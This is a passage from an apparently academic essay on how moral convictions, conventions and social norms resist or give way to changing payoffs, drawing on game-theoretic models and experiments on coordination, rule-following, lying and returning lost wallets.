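A conviction that permits retaliation avoids this problem. If an owner feels guilt of 3 about fishing only when the other stays out, the threat to retaliate is credible again, and the minimum discount factor is (6 − 3)/(6 − 1), or 0.6. A social norm works like this because people feel bound by it only while others comply. That condition makes the norm fragile when others stop complying, but it also helps people deter the first breach.

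The owners could also reverse roles after a breach, so that the offender stays out and the injured owner fishes. The injured owner would get 6, and the offender would get 0, which is better than the −2 he would get by fishing too. Since neither would gain by departing from this arrangement, the threat is credible, and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter the breach. But both have to understand that it is now the offender's turn to stay out, and the injured owner has to be willing to do something he believes is wrong. An owner with an absolute conviction could not make either threat, so he would need somebody else to enforce the rule.

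Economists have found a similar problem with altruism. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, modelled two people who can give each other gifts and care somewhat about each other's payoff. In this model, altruism reduces the temptation to stop giving, but altruists also keep giving something after cooperation breaks down, so a breakdown hurts them less.

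Which effect is larger depends on how steeply the cost of giving rises with the size of the gift. If the cost is the square of the gift, more altruism always makes cooperation easier. If it is the fourth power, small gifts cost almost nothing, so even slightly altruistic people keep exchanging them after a betrayal. Two selfish people then need a discount factor of 0.25 to sustain the most beneficial exchange of gifts. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of one fifth and their own four fifths, they need about 0.37. If they value both payoffs equally, their interests don't conflict and they need no threat.

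Nakao cites evidence from small loans in which borrowers guarantee one another's debts. Such a system had worked well in rural Germany but failed in Ireland in the late nineteenth century, and one explanation is that close neighbours could not credibly threaten to punish defaulters. A study of Thai borrowers also linked closer ties to poorer repayment. This evidence bears only indirectly on moral convictions, because neighbours may be lenient out of affection, while a person who thinks default is wrong may be eager to punish it.

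### How one defection spreads

With more than two actors, the effect of a change in payoffs also depends on how much the actors differ. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes people deciding whether to join a riot. A person's *threshold* is the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. Restraint can have thresholds too, since some people will hold back only if nearly everyone else does.

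In a hypothetical harbour, ten boat owners all stay out of the bay. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other owners who must stay out for that owner to stay out too. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one owner at each, so all of them are met. Then the owner with a threshold of 5 gets an unusually good offer for his fish and goes in.

| Owners still staying out | Others whom each of them sees staying out | Who goes in next |
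|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | The owner who needs 9 |
| 8 | 7 | The owner who needs 8 |
| 7 | 6 | The owner who needs 7 |
| 6 | 5 | The owner who needs 6 |
| 5 | 4 | Nobody |

The number of owners staying out falls from ten to five, although the payoffs changed for only one of them. If the owner with a threshold of 8 had stayed out from conviction, whatever the others did, only the owner with a threshold of 9 would have followed the owner whose payoffs changed, and eight owners would still have stayed out.

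If the owner who needs only one other had become unconditional instead, the cascade would still have ended at five, because it never reached him. A conviction does the most good in people who would otherwise be among the first to defect. It also matters who defects first, since nobody follows the owner who needs nine others, but everyone eventually follows the one who would have stayed out alone.

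A change in payoffs that affects everyone can do even more damage. Suppose higher fish prices make every owner slightly warier, so that each needs one more owner to stay out than before. The thresholds now run from 1 to 10. The owner with a threshold of 10 goes in, because there are only nine others. That leaves too few staying out for the next owner, and so on until all ten are fishing. If the owner whose threshold used to be 8 had been unconditional, nine owners would have stayed out.

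Granovetter gives a similar example. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person breaks a window, a second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." By the same reasoning, if restraint collapses in one harbour and survives in the next, we may learn very little about how honest the owners are.

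The same sensitivity appears when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter also gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied how widely they were spread. As the standard deviation approached about 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 just past that point. But real people are less mechanical, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what each person does can make the outcome less sensitive to such details, and so more predictable.

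People also give more weight to some of those around them than to others. Granovetter considered a man who will join a riot once 50% of the crowd is rioting, in a crowd where 48 people out of 100 are. Among strangers, he would stand by. But if he has 20 friends there, 15 of them are rioting, and each friend counts double, he effectively sees 52.5% rioting and joins in. Over 11 years in 70 villages in Bangladesh, a woman's use of contraception was correlated with its use among others of her own religion, but had no significant relationship with its use among people of the other religion in the same village. The women may have been following a norm within their own religious group or simply learning about contraception from people they knew.

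### Long persistence and sudden change

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) argues that norms typically respond very slowly to changes in payoffs, and then shift suddenly. Young uses "social norm" broadly, for anything from etiquette to moral duty, as long as people want to conform when they expect others to.

In Young's models, people meet at random, see a sample of what others have done, and usually make the best choice given what they have seen. Occasionally they do something else, because they are careless, want to experiment or have private reasons. In a city with 100 bakers who all close on Sundays and face the original payoffs, the required confidence of 2/3 becomes the share of the others who must close for closing to be worthwhile. About a third of the bakers would have to open for reasons like these at around the same time before the rest wanted to follow.

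If the temptation rises from 3 to 3.5, about a fifth of shops opening would be enough to make the rest follow. If it rises to 3.9, about one in twenty would be enough. Nearly every shop stays closed on Sundays as the temptation rises. Then a handful of bakers open in the same week, and soon everyone does. Such mistakes may be no more common than before, but the convention can no longer absorb them now that the temptation is higher.

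Restoring the old arrangement may be harder than losing it. With the original payoffs, about two thirds of the bakers would have to close by mistake before the rest wanted to close again. Young shows that when people rarely depart from their best choice, a population in such a game spends most of its time in the equilibrium that is harder to upset, even if everyone would be better off in the other one. For bakers who follow only a convention, that is the equilibrium in which everyone opens on Sunday. If all the bakers had convictions that made them feel guilt of 1 for opening, the numbers would be reversed, and two thirds would have to open to end Sunday closing, while one third would have to close to restore it.

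A norm can also persist after it has stopped being useful. After American retirement benefits changed in the early 1960s, people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with about the same expected benefits, yet a disproportionate number still retired at 65 until well into the 1990s. Families in China followed a far more harmful norm, binding their daughters' feet because they feared that the girls would otherwise not find good husbands. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, note that the government began trying to abolish foot binding in 1665, but most women in the rural north still had bound feet at the start of the twentieth century. Families there began to give up the practice in the 1910s, and it was gone about 30 years later.

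Young attributes this change, following the political scientist Gerry Mackie, to reformers who organised "natural foot societies". Families who joined promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Stopping alone put a daughter's marriage at risk, but the shared promise gave her a supply of possible husbands. Earlier bans had prohibited footbinding without changing what families expected of one another.

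The bakers could get stuck in the same way. Suppose two open shops would now attract shoppers from neighbouring towns, so that each baker would get 5 if both opened but still only 3 if she opened alone. Both would do better if both opened, but a baker who is 90% sure that her rival will close still does best to close, because closing is the better choice whenever she is more than 83% sure. Guilt of 1 lowers that threshold to 67%, and guilt of 2 lowers it to 50%, so the convictions that protect a useful restraint from passing temptation also make an outdated one harder to abandon. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes societies caught in such "conformity traps" even when their members would prefer to change.

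When following a norm becomes more harmful to them, people sometimes keep the norm but change what it requires. European gentlemen who refused a duel risked losing their honour, and duels became deadlier as duellists moved from broadswords to rapiers and then to pistols. French duellists responded by going back to rapiers and adopting rules that limited serious injury, while those in England and the United States kept their pistols. French authorities tried and failed nine times in the nineteenth century to enforce a ban. Young points out that the legislators and opinion makers who were best placed to end duelling also had the most to lose by refusing a challenge.

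## Experiments that change the payoffs after a convention has formed

According to an idea that goes back to Hume, conventions tend to turn into norms. If so, a convention should withstand more temptation than the calculations for the bakers imply. After enough closed Sundays, a baker might stay closed even when opening alone would pay more.

This is hard to test in a real town because nobody can be sure what kept the shops closed. In a laboratory, experimenters can watch a convention form among strangers, then change the payoffs and see who still follows it.

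### A reason to break the convention

Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, changed the payoffs for the groups of three who earned tokens by all pressing the same coloured button. The players, students in Exeter and Trento, could not talk to one another and did not know who their partners were. For nine rounds, each player got 10 tokens if all three matched and nothing if they didn't. Before the tenth and last round, one player in each group learned that the payoffs had changed.

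| The tempted player's choice | Payoff to that player | Payoff to each partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the group's colour** | 200 | 200 |
| **Switch** | 300 | 0 |

Each token was worth three cents, so switching would earn the tempted player €3 and cost each partner €6. The partners did not know about the change, so the player could expect them to press the usual button. They would find out afterwards what had happened, but by then the game would be over and the three would never meet again.

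Guala reports that only 29% of the tempted players switched, although a purely self-interested player would have switched regardless of how confident they were in their partners. The repeated game had 141 participants in 47 groups, so this figure is based on only a few dozen decisions.

Some of these players may have cared about other people's earnings. Guala and Mittone therefore compared them with people who had no history together, using a game played only once. Two players chose a colour, and a third saw their choices before deciding between the same payoffs. Of the third players, 68% switched.

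Nine rounds of pressing the same button apparently raised the share of people who held back from 32% to 71%. Bicchieri's formula, U = m − kL, does not predict this increase if k is a fixed trait. Keeping to the colour is worth 200 and switching is worth 300 − 200k, so anyone with a k above 0.5 should hold back, with or without a shared history. The history must have made people more sensitive to the harm or persuaded more of them that a norm applied.

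Guala considers whether the players were just acting out of habit. He cites a later experiment by Hodgson and colleagues with four rounds of temptation instead of one. If this were habit, players should have learned to take the money, but they conformed about as often in the fourth of these rounds as in the first. He also cites evidence that small changes in payoffs can disrupt coordination, though that study was about focal points and is weaker evidence about rules people have practised.

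The players also do not seem to have been repaying their partners for sticking to the convention in the last round. In one version, a computer made the partners' final choices, so there was no kindness to repay, and the results were the same.

Guala uses these results against Lewis, who traced any duty to follow a convention to prudence and concern for others. The new payoffs made it prudent to switch, and the one-shot game suggests that concern for others alone restrains only about a third of people. Guala concludes that repetition gives a convention a normative force of its own, which Lewis's model leaves out. He leaves open whether this force comes from a joint commitment, as Gilbert believes, or from something else.

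The experiment shows that history matters, but during the nine rounds the players earned money as a team as well as establishing a convention. They may therefore have felt an obligation to their partners rather than to pressing the red button. Separating the two would require a comparison group that earned money together for nine rounds without settling on a regular way of doing it.

It is also unclear whether the result counts as a social norm. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue that people create social norms by expressing support for them to one another, often without words, and that expectations alone are not enough. Guala and Mittone's players could only press buttons. On this view, either repeatedly pressing red expressed support for it, or the players felt a pressure that was not yet a social norm.

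### Asking people what they approve of

Guala and Mittone inferred a sense of obligation from what people gave up. Przepiorka, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2022), in *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)*, also measured it as conventions formed in their experiment. They recorded what participants thought people ought to do, what participants believed others thought, and whether they approved of what others did.

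*The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2020) examines how unequal payoffs and focal points affect which convention emerges. In a volunteer's dilemma, one person has to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit. Suppose a faulty alarm wakes three neighbours every night, and any one of them can go out and stop it. Silence is worth 8 to each, and whoever goes out loses 3. Taking turns could become the convention, and each neighbour would then get 21 over three nights. The convention could also be that the one who lives nearest always goes, which would give that neighbour 15 and the others 24 each.

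In the 2022 study, conventions gained normative force even within a short experiment, and this made them resistant to changes in economic incentives. The resistance was greatest when a convention gave people equal outcomes and incentives changed relatively little.

Two features of Guala and Mittone's experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Their convention gave all three players the same payoff, and one that favoured a single player might have held up less well. They also tested only one size of temptation. An obligation that outweighs €3 may not outweigh €300, and the 2022 results suggest that people will abandon obligations acquired through a convention if the gain is large enough.

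### Three reasons to keep a bad convention

The same resistance can be harmful when a convention is no longer useful. The bakers might keep their shops closed even if both would now do better with both shops open, for any of three reasons. A baker may feel she owes it to her rival to stay closed (*acquired obligation*). She may know that he would like to open too, but not want to be the only one who does (*fear of moving first*). Or she may not realise that he wants to open (*ignorance of what others want*).

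The remedy depends on the reason. If the bakers don't know each other's wishes, a frank conversation may be enough. If they are afraid of moving first, they also need to agree on a date, and each must believe the other will keep to it. A baker who feels obliged may need her rival to release her.

Guala and Mittone's experiment isolates obligation fairly well, because the tempted player gained by moving alone and knew exactly what the partners stood to lose. To test the other two reasons, we need experiments in which a new convention would be better for nearly everyone but a player who moves to it alone ends up worse off.

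### When players can't see what others want

In *Everybody's Doing It*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2016) had groups of 6 or 11 people in Amsterdam choose between two doors for 50 rounds. Each door had a value that was the same for the whole group, plus a random amount that differed from player to player. Players saw only the total, so they could not be sure which door the others preferred. They gained points for every other member who chose the same door and lost points for everyone who chose the other.

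Door A was initially worth about 60 points more than Door B, and groups settled on it. Its lead then shrank, and after round 25 Door B was worth more. In groups of six, each match with another player added 8 points in the weak version of the game and 16 in the strong version, and each mismatch subtracted the same amount. A player who moved to Door B alone therefore lost 80 or 160 points from matching. If Door B was worth 20 points more, a player would score more by moving once two of the other five had moved in the weak version, or three in the strong version.

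| Version | Groups of 6 that stayed with Door A | Groups of 11 that stayed with Door A |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 3 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| **Strong** | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

In some rounds, Door B happened to be worth more than Door A to every member of a group. The whole group still chose Door A in more than 80% of these rounds in the strong version and about 30% in the weak version.

The two versions show that groups are more likely to stay put when a player who moves alone loses more, but in both, players were also unsure what the others wanted. Smerdon and colleagues therefore reran the strong version and let four groups of six see each door's value for every player, though not one another's random amounts. All four groups moved to Door B. Moving alone still meant losing as much as before, so uncertainty about what others wanted seems to have been necessary to keep the earlier groups at Door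 A.

In another eight groups of six, players could anonymously post which door they intended to choose. All eight groups switched to Door B at around the time it became more valuable. The posts could reduce both ignorance and fear, since players could learn from them what others wanted and what they were about to do.

The posts worked even though every player went against their own at least once. Unlike a baker who promises to close, players had no reason to mislead one another, because whether a player planned to choose Door A or Door B, they wanted the others to choose the same door.

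### When everyone knows that most want change

In *Social Change and the Conformity Trap*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2017) gave players most of the relevant information from the start. Groups of 20 students in San Diego met in random pairs for 31 rounds and chose blue or green. At first, blue was worth 30 to everybody and green was worth 20. In each later round, every player who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of permanently switching preference, so that green became worth 30 to them and blue 20. Players knew this, so they could work out that a majority would probably prefer green by round 8, and about 96% by the last round.

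If paired players chose different colours, each paid a penalty of 4 for every other group member who had chosen the opposite colour. The first person to try green therefore paid 76. Even someone who preferred green ended that round with −46, compared with 20 for staying with blue.

We can work out how many people have to move before moving pays. Let f be the share of the others who choose green, b the extra value of green to someone who prefers it, and p the penalty for being the only one to choose it. A person who chooses green meets a blue player with probability 1 − f and then pays (1 − f)p, so the average penalty is (1 − f)²p. For a person who chooses blue, it is f²p. Green is at least as good when

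b ≥ p[(1 − f)² − f²] = p(1 − 2f),

which gives

f ≥ 1/2 − b/(2p).

When b is 10 and p is 76, about 43% of the others have to choose green. Other treatments changed these numbers or gave players another reason to move.

| Treatment | Share of others needed | Groups that stayed with blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Original payoffs** | 43% | 6 of 6 |
| **Green worth 50 to those who prefer it** | 30% | 0 of 6 |
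| **Penalty a quarter as large** | 24% | 1 of 6 |
| **Players set the penalty for their partners** | Varied | 5 of 6 |
| **Bonus for early movers if the group follows** | 43%, ignoring the bonus | 3 of 6 |

With the original payoffs, up to three people in a group tried green at once, but that was never enough to get the others to switch. When green was worth 50, every group switched. The best time would have been round 4, but the groups reached the required share between rounds 7 and 20. The bonus encouraged more people to try green, but in groups that didn't switch, players earned less on average than those in the original treatment.

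When players could set the penalties for choosing green, those penalties tended to rise over time, although players might have been expected to lower them. People who preferred green but were still choosing blue set penalties at least as high as people who preferred blue did, so an observer would have thought they opposed green. As long as the people who preferred green doubted that change would come, they had reason to discourage partners from trying it, because they also lost from a mismatch.

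*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports a larger version with 1,020 participants in 54 groups. A threshold model predicted that groups would change if the required share was below about 35%, but not if it was higher. The prediction was correct for 96% of the groups. The people who started a change tended to dislike conformity more than others did and to be more willing to take risks.

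### Why some groups get out

Smerdon and colleagues' players switched once they knew which door was better for the group, but Andreoni and colleagues' players mostly knew what others wanted and never switched under the original payoffs. Timing may explain the difference. Players who could see the common values all saw Door B overtake Door A in the same round, which gave them an obvious moment to switch. Preferences for green spread one person at a time, so no round stood out. The 2017 paper also found that an opinion poll could make change more likely, which fits this explanation. But the comparison is at most suggestive, because the groups also differed in size and only four groups of six saw the common values.

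In other experiments, groups did not stay trapped in the worse convention. Andreoni and colleagues cite work by Hossain and Morgan in which people chose between two technologies that became more useful as more people adopted them. Even groups that had to start with the worse technology moved to the better one. In an experiment by Brandts and Cooper, groups stuck in a bad equilibrium got out when the benefits of cooperating rose for all members at once.

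People may also break a convention on purpose to persuade others, which Young's model of occasional mistakes leaves out. Andreoni and colleagues note that Friedman observed such attempts in a 1996 experiment. In the two-door study, groups moved to Door B only if at least one member had chosen it twice in a row while most of the others were still choosing Door A. These members may not have caused the change, since people may be more willing to persist when they sense that the group is ready to follow.

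The doors and colours experiments suggest that acquired obligation did little to keep groups to their conventions, though neither experiment measured it. All 12 groups that could post their intentions or see the common values left Door A, and all six groups left blue when green was worth 50. If repetition had made players feel bound to a door or a colour for its own sake, at least some of these groups should have stayed.

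This can be reconciled with Guala and Mittone's result if the obligation people acquire is to their partners. In their experiment, players who gave in to temptation would have taken €6 from each of two people who were relying on them, whereas a group that moves to a better door together lets nobody down. If this is right, an acquired obligation can protect a convention from someone who would profit at the others' expense, without preventing the group from abandoning the convention once its members want to. The evidence for this comes from comparing separate experiments in which no participant faced both situations.

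Handshaking may illustrate why it matters whether payoffs change for everyone at once. Smerdon and colleagues used it as an example of a custom that had outlived its original purpose, supposedly to show that neither person held a weapon. Many American school administrators banned handshakes at graduation ceremonies during the 2009 flu epidemic, and the British Olympic team avoided them in 2012, but most people went on shaking hands. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) points out that handshaking suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 arrived. Everyone then had the same new reason to stop and knew that others had it too, so a person who didn't shake hands no longer risked seeming rude.

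### Small sums and short histories

The sums in these experiments were small. Guala and Mittone's tempted players gained €3 by breaking the convention. A player who moved to Door B alone lost at most about 32 cents in missed matches, and being the first to choose green cost about $2. With so little money at stake, people could afford both to stay loyal to a convention and to risk changing it. Larger stakes might therefore weaken obligation and strengthen the fear of moving first.

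The participants also had only a short history together, since the doors experiment took about an hour and the colours experiment less than 70 minutes. Guala expects the pressure to conform to be stronger among relatives, friends and colleagues who deal with one another indefinitely. That is plausible, but experiments on strangers can't confirm it, and people who have known each other for years may also forgive a breach more easily. Most participants were students, who may be more used to experiments and less used to having others depend on them than a baker who runs a shop.

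*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) found that these risks also promote cooperation. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) compares two long-term experiments, one from before COVID-19 and one from after it began. Groups had to reach a target for their contributions, and the risk they faced changed between 60% and 90%. This changed the danger to the whole group, whereas Guala and Mittone changed what one member could gain by letting the others down.

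## Experiments that raise the price of moral conviction

The students who learned to press red together had no moral view about the colour when they arrived. Experimenters can create a convention within an hour, but they can't assign people moral convictions. Instead, they can give people a rule that nobody enforces, or a chance to lie or keep a stranger's money, and see how many hold back as they have to give up more to do so.

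### Waiting at a red light

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 people, most of them Americans working online. In the main task, each person moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with $1 and lost five cents every second until they finished. The researchers told participants that the rule was to wait for the light to turn green, which took 12 seconds, but also that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible. Nothing stopped them from going through on red.

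People who waited for the light typically earned about 35 cents, and people who jumped it earned about 85. Everyone acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty, yet 70% waited. When participants first had to answer two questions about what each choice would earn them, 58% waited, so some of the obedience probably came from people who hadn't thought much about the money.

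The result doesn't seem to depend on traffic lights or on patience. About 60% waited when a cross replaced the light, and so did about 60% of students in a Nottingham laboratory. In another task, which involved no waiting, the rule was to put balls in a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. An average of 56% obeyed across five countries. When the same people did this task twice, a month apart, 61% obeyed the first time and 62% the second.

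A 2021 online repeat of the traffic-light experiment had a very different result, with only 25% of participants waiting, according to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*. Gächter and colleagues distrust this result because 60% of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were hiding their location, and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Of those who had, 15% waited, compared with 32% of the others. People may therefore learn to ignore a pointless rule. But in the main study, people who did the task three times in a row after answering the questions about earnings waited more often after the first time, with 50% waiting the first time, 63% the second and 59% the third.

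Few people can believe that moving a circle past a red dot is wrong in itself. Those who waited may have been respecting rules in general, or the experimenter who set this one. Gächter and colleagues accept that the experimenter's wishes mattered, but reply that rules by their nature demand something of people. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a general readiness to obey than about any particular moral belief.

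### Who waits when others don't

To find out whose obedience depended on other people, Gächter and colleagues asked a new group what they would do in five situations, ranging from hardly anyone else waiting to nearly everyone waiting. A second group considered situations that differed in how many others disapproved of jumping the light. Participants' pay depended on their answer for the one situation that matched what earlier participants had actually done or thought.

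| What the person would do | As the share of others who wait changes | As the share of others who disapprove of jumping changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait in all five situations** | 20% | 19% |
| **Jump in all five** | 34% | 29% |
| **Wait once the share is high enough** | 31% | 30% |
| **Follow some other pattern** | 15% | 22% |

With the results of a later repeat added, 22% or 23% of people followed the rule unconditionally. About three in ten followed it only if enough others did or cared. This second group had little reason to jump in the original task. People who guessed how many would wait gave a median answer of 60%, which was about right, and 90% of those asked thought most people would consider jumping at least somewhat inappropriate.

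In their second round, some participants watched the circles of one to six earlier participants before deciding whether to wait. Among those with nobody to watch in that round, 77% waited. Seeing one person jump the light in a group of two or more lowered that share by about eight percentage points, and when all six jumped, 55% still waited. Seeing everyone wait made almost no difference. People who had watched others jump were also slightly more likely to jump when they did the task alone again.

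After seeing six people jump, 55% of participants waited, much more than the 28% who said they would wait if hardly anyone else did. One likely reason is that participants had seen only six strangers jump and could still believe that most people waited. The 55% also includes people who had not first answered the questions about earnings. Among those who had, the share who waited was lower but never fell below 40%.

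Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, tested whether people's obedience to a rule depends on who breaks it. They asked 7,033 Americans to move a circle up a Y-shaped path. The rule was to take the branch that paid 50 cents instead of the one that paid $1. Before choosing, each person watched seven others. When all seven obeyed, 60.2% of participants obeyed too, compared with 54.5% when one of the seven broke the rule.

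The researchers also grouped people by whether they saw a photograph of a dress as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot experiment, people favoured their own dress group when dividing money about as much as Democrats and Republicans favoured their own party. Yet the rule-breaker's group made little difference. Obedience fell by 8 percentage points when all seven people belonged to the participant's own group and by 5.6 when all belonged to the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Granovetter's rioter counted each friend double, but these participants seem to have given a rule-breaker about the same weight whether or not they shared a group. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that this might change if the rule had a moral meaning or distinguished one group from another.

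### Adding harm and punishment

Gächter and colleagues then gave people further reasons to wait. In the second version of the task, jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. The third and fourth versions kept the donation, and people who jumped the light also risked losing all the money they had earned in the task.

| Version | Share who waited | Share of a separate group who would wait in all five situations |
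|---|---|---|
| **No harm and no penalty** | 55% | 27% |
| **Jumping cancels the donation** | 61% | 39% |
| **10% chance of a penalty as well** | 62% | 41% |
| **90% chance of a penalty as well** | 78% | 57% |

The donation is the most informative addition, because it gave the rule a purpose without making obedience profitable. It raised the share who waited by only about 7 percentage points, but the share who would wait regardless of what others did or thought rose by 12. A moral reason may therefore do more to make people's restraint independent of others than to increase how many people wait in ordinary conditions.

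The weak penalty left jumping profitable. Someone with a 10% chance of losing 85 cents would still earn about 77 cents on average by jumping, compared with 35 for waiting. With a 90% chance, the average fell to about 9 cents, so a self-interested person would do better to wait. Many of the 57% in the last row were probably protecting their earnings, so we can't count them all as acting from conviction. Even with a 90% chance of punishment, 22% jumped. Some may have been gambling, and about 6% of those asked said they would jump in every situation.

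In most versions, waiting cost people about 50 cents. The results show how far restraint depends on others' behaviour, harm and punishment, but not what would happen if waiting cost $20. Experiments on lying have varied the stakes much more.

### Paying people more to lie

Researchers often study lying by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. They can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can tell that some people in a group did if the group reports high-paying numbers more often than chance would explain.

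Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, ran two versions of this game at the University of California, San Diego, with prizes of $1, $5, $20 or $50. In the first, people won if they reported a five. In the second, they thought of a number before rolling and won if they said the die had matched it. Participants in the first version might suspect that a hidden camera was recording the die, but a camera couldn't expose a lie in the second because only they knew the number.

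If everyone were honest, one in six would win. Suppose a share h of the people whose roll didn't win lied about it, and nobody lied to lose. The share who claimed the prize would then be

1/6 + (5/6)h,

so we can work back from the claims to h.

| Prize | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimed to have rolled a five** | 25% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| **Implied share of liars (h)** | 10% | 15% | 20% | 8% |
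| **Claimed to have thought of the right number** | 32% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| **Implied share of liars (h)** | 18% | 36% | 29% | 39% |

Each figure for claims comes from only 75 people, so an implied share can easily be off by 10 percentage points. The overall pattern is still clear. Larger prizes increased lying when people reported a number they had thought of, but not when they reported a number on the die.

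Kajackaite and Gneezy explain the difference by separating two costs. Roughly, a person lies if

gain > C + F,

where C is how much the person minds lying and F is the fear of exposure. They assume that C stays fixed, while F grows with the gain and with the chance of exposure. A $50 prize for reporting a five may make people wonder what will happen to them if they lie. When nothing can expose a lie, F disappears and only C holds people back. If this is right, people can look as though their honesty has no price when a larger prize is simply making them more cautious.

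Most earlier studies had used games like the first version. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016; accepted version 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The stakes ranged from a few cents to $50 and made almost no difference, though the $50 stake came from Kajackaite and Gneezy's own experiment.

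Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments on why people are honest. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the share of winning draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won looks less suspicious when most people win, so participants apparently cared about being seen as honest. They also lied less when a computer recorded what they had drawn. But concern for reputation alone could not explain the results of the 90 studies, and the models that fitted all the evidence also included a wish to be honest.

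Abeler and colleagues also tested whether people's honesty depends on what they expect others to report. They led some participants to expect more winning reports from others, moving their estimates by over 20 percentage points, but these participants were no more likely to claim a win themselves. Truth-telling in this setting therefore looks more like a moral norm than waiting at the red light does.

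*Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) gives a reason for caution about that conclusion. In the experiment, 560 people in Rennes reported numbers over 20 rounds, and some of them learned after each round how many members of their group had told the truth. This information had little effect on average, because people who had overestimated how many others lied became less likely to lie, while those who had underestimated it became more likely to. Average honesty can therefore stay the same even when many people's honesty depends on others.

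Le Maux and colleagues also varied the top payment, from 60 cents to €6 and then €24. Lying fell sharply at €24. Because the computers recorded each number that participants saw, the drop fits the idea that larger stakes make people more afraid of exposure. Participants said afterwards that they had not worried about punishment, but they may still have been embarrassed to be seen lying for €24.

Fear of exposure can't explain everything, however. In a German study, people tossed a coin at home and reported the result by telephone. They cheated very little, even though nobody could have checked. Kajackaite and Gneezy don't explain the difference. The participants were a cross-section of the German public rather than students, and people at home may also think about lying differently from people playing a game for money in a laboratory.

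How the experimenter describes a lie may matter more than how much it pays. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe a 2013 experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which participants played chief executives who had to report their company's earnings. A false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while the payment for the truth varied from 1.5 francs down to 0.3. As the payment for the truth fell, the share who lied rose from 18% to 79%. Most participants were thus willing to report falsely for an extra 1.2 francs or less. They had heard that the false report was legal, and may have seen it as a business decision rather than a lie.

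### Why fuller wallets come back more often

In these experiments, larger gains from dishonesty sometimes increased lying and sometimes had no effect or reduced it, perhaps because people feared exposure. Larger gains also made people more honest in one very large field experiment.

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry, then left. Each wallet was transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained $13.45, adjusted for local prices.

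Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. They then asked members of the public and academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | None | $13.45 | $94.15 |
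|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallets reported in the three countries** | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| **The public's average prediction** | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| **Economists' average prediction** | 69% | 69% | 66% |

Employees don't seem to have been afraid of getting caught, since security cameras, witnesses and stricter laws on lost property did not explain the effect of the money. Employees also returned over 98% of the money in the wallets that the researchers collected, so they were not reporting the wallets and pocketing the cash. Surveys found no evidence that people expected a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

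Cohn and colleagues propose two motives for returning a wallet. The first is concern for the owner, which they tested by leaving the key out of some wallets. A key is useful only to the owner, and employees reported wallets with keys 9 percentage points more often than wallets without them. The second motive is a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money, whereas the key made no clear difference.

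This suggests a change to the usual model of guilt as a cost. If guilt is a fixed amount, a large enough gain must eventually outweigh it. But suppose an employee's guilt about keeping a wallet is 1.5 times the money in it, concern for the owner is worth 2 to her, and writing to him costs her 5 in time and trouble. She reports a wallet containing m if

1.5m + 2 ≥ m + 5,

which means that m must be at least 6. She ignores an empty wallet and returns one with 100 in it. If her guilt were only half the money, more money would make her less likely to report it. A conviction can therefore survive any increase in the gain, even though she weighs it against her interests, if the guilt grows faster than the gain does.

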